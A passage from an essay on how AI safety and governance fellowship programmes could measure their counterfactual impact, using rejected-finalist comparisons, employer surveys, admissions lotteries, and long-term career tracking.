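The fellowships may not have caused the whole 30-point gap. Selectors may have noticed qualities that later helped the fellows get jobs, and the method removes only differences that stay the same over time. Still, the method gives much stronger evidence than a list of alumni jobs, and AI programmes could copy it because they already keep records of their applicants.

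At MATS, application scores predict mentors' ratings poorly, which suggests that applicants just above and below the cutoff are often similar. But MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, so some people rejected in one year may get in later. Moving them into the accepted group would overstate the programme's effect, since people who reapply are probably more committed. Keeping them in the rejected group is safer, though it would understate the effect.

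Rejected applicants may also join a different fellowship. If GovAI's rejected finalists went to ERA and did as well as GovAI's fellows, GovAI's own counterfactual impact would be small, even if fellowships as a whole made a large difference.

### Asking employers

Unlike fellows, employers know whom they would have hired instead of a programme's graduate. A programme could ask the hiring manager whether the second choice was about as good, much worse or nonexistent. The answer would give a rough idea of displacement, although managers may not want to admit that the person they hired was barely better than the second choice.

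Talos Network writes that employers in 80,000 Hours' 2025 survey named it a top source of new AI policy talent, ahead of several older organisations. This is encouraging, but employers can only name programmes they know, and they see the graduates they interview or hire rather than the ones who left the field. The ranking also doesn't show whether Talos made its fellows better candidates or selected people who were already strong.

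### Drawing lots

Random allocation deals with that problem, because chance decides who gets a place. Animal Advocacy Careers tried it with two services, offering a one-hour careers call to 68 of 134 applicants and a nine-week online course to 161 of 321. The others received an apology and no service.

Six months later, the charity asked both groups about their attitudes, plans, actions and expected impact. In the group offered a call, roughly an extra one in ten people said they had found a new role that could help animals. The course seemed to have more effect on people's career plans. The charity took these results as tentative evidence that both services worked.

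But many participants didn't answer the second survey, especially those who had received nothing, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn profiles, which didn't require a survey response. The results looked promising, but the follow-up lasted only 7.5 to 13 months.

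A governance fellowship could use a lottery without admitting unsuitable people. It might give 20 of its 30 places to the clear favourites, then draw lots among 20 equally good candidates for the other ten. Each mentor would have to be willing to take any candidate in the draw for their place.

One intake would be too small to measure the effect. Suppose that 70% of the winners and 50% of the losers later work in AI governance. With ten people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 42 points. After five intakes, with 50 people in each group, it would be about 19 points, just small enough to distinguish the effect from zero. Programmes could reach that sample size sooner by pooling their results.

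*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist new to the field, audits 17 programmes, including Talos, ERA and Horizon. The specialist accepts that people in an urgent field may prefer building programmes to evaluating them, but argues that programmes could study past applicants with few resources and without slowing anything down. The obvious first step is to compare participants with rejected finalists. An admissions lottery takes longer, but may be worth planning for the next few intakes.

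### Judging a policy career

Research careers are easier to track because researchers publish. MATS reports that its researchers have helped write more than 115 papers, with over 5,200 citations. Other people can read and criticise those papers, although the figures don't show whether the papers made AI safer.

A congressional aide's best work may be a private briefing that persuades a senator to drop a harmful amendment. The aide's name won't appear on the briefing, and several other people may claim credit. Confidentiality rules can prevent an official from describing what happened. An election can also defeat a good employee's policy work, and a bill that a careless employee helped pass can later turn out to be harmful.

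Job titles are therefore only a starting point. Programmes would need to ask what people do and collect different information as their careers develop:

| When | What to record | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At application | Current job, plans and other offers | What the person might have done anyway |
| After 1 year | Job, time spent on AI, how they got the post, who else the employer would have hired | Entry into the field and displacement |
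| After 3 years | Promotions, further fellowships, proposals or rules they worked on | Whether the effect lasts |
| After 5 years | Decisions they influenced, people they supervise, reasons for leaving | Influence and growth of the field |

The programme should collect the same information from rejected finalists, having asked their permission when they applied. It could pay both groups to answer, as a commenter on the Animal Advocacy Careers study suggested, and use public profiles to find out what happened to people who don't respond.

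By the fifth year, the programme could also examine a few claimed policy successes in detail. If a former fellow says she changed a reporting rule, an evaluator could compare the drafts, talk to the official who approved the change, and ask someone who opposed it what would have happened without her.
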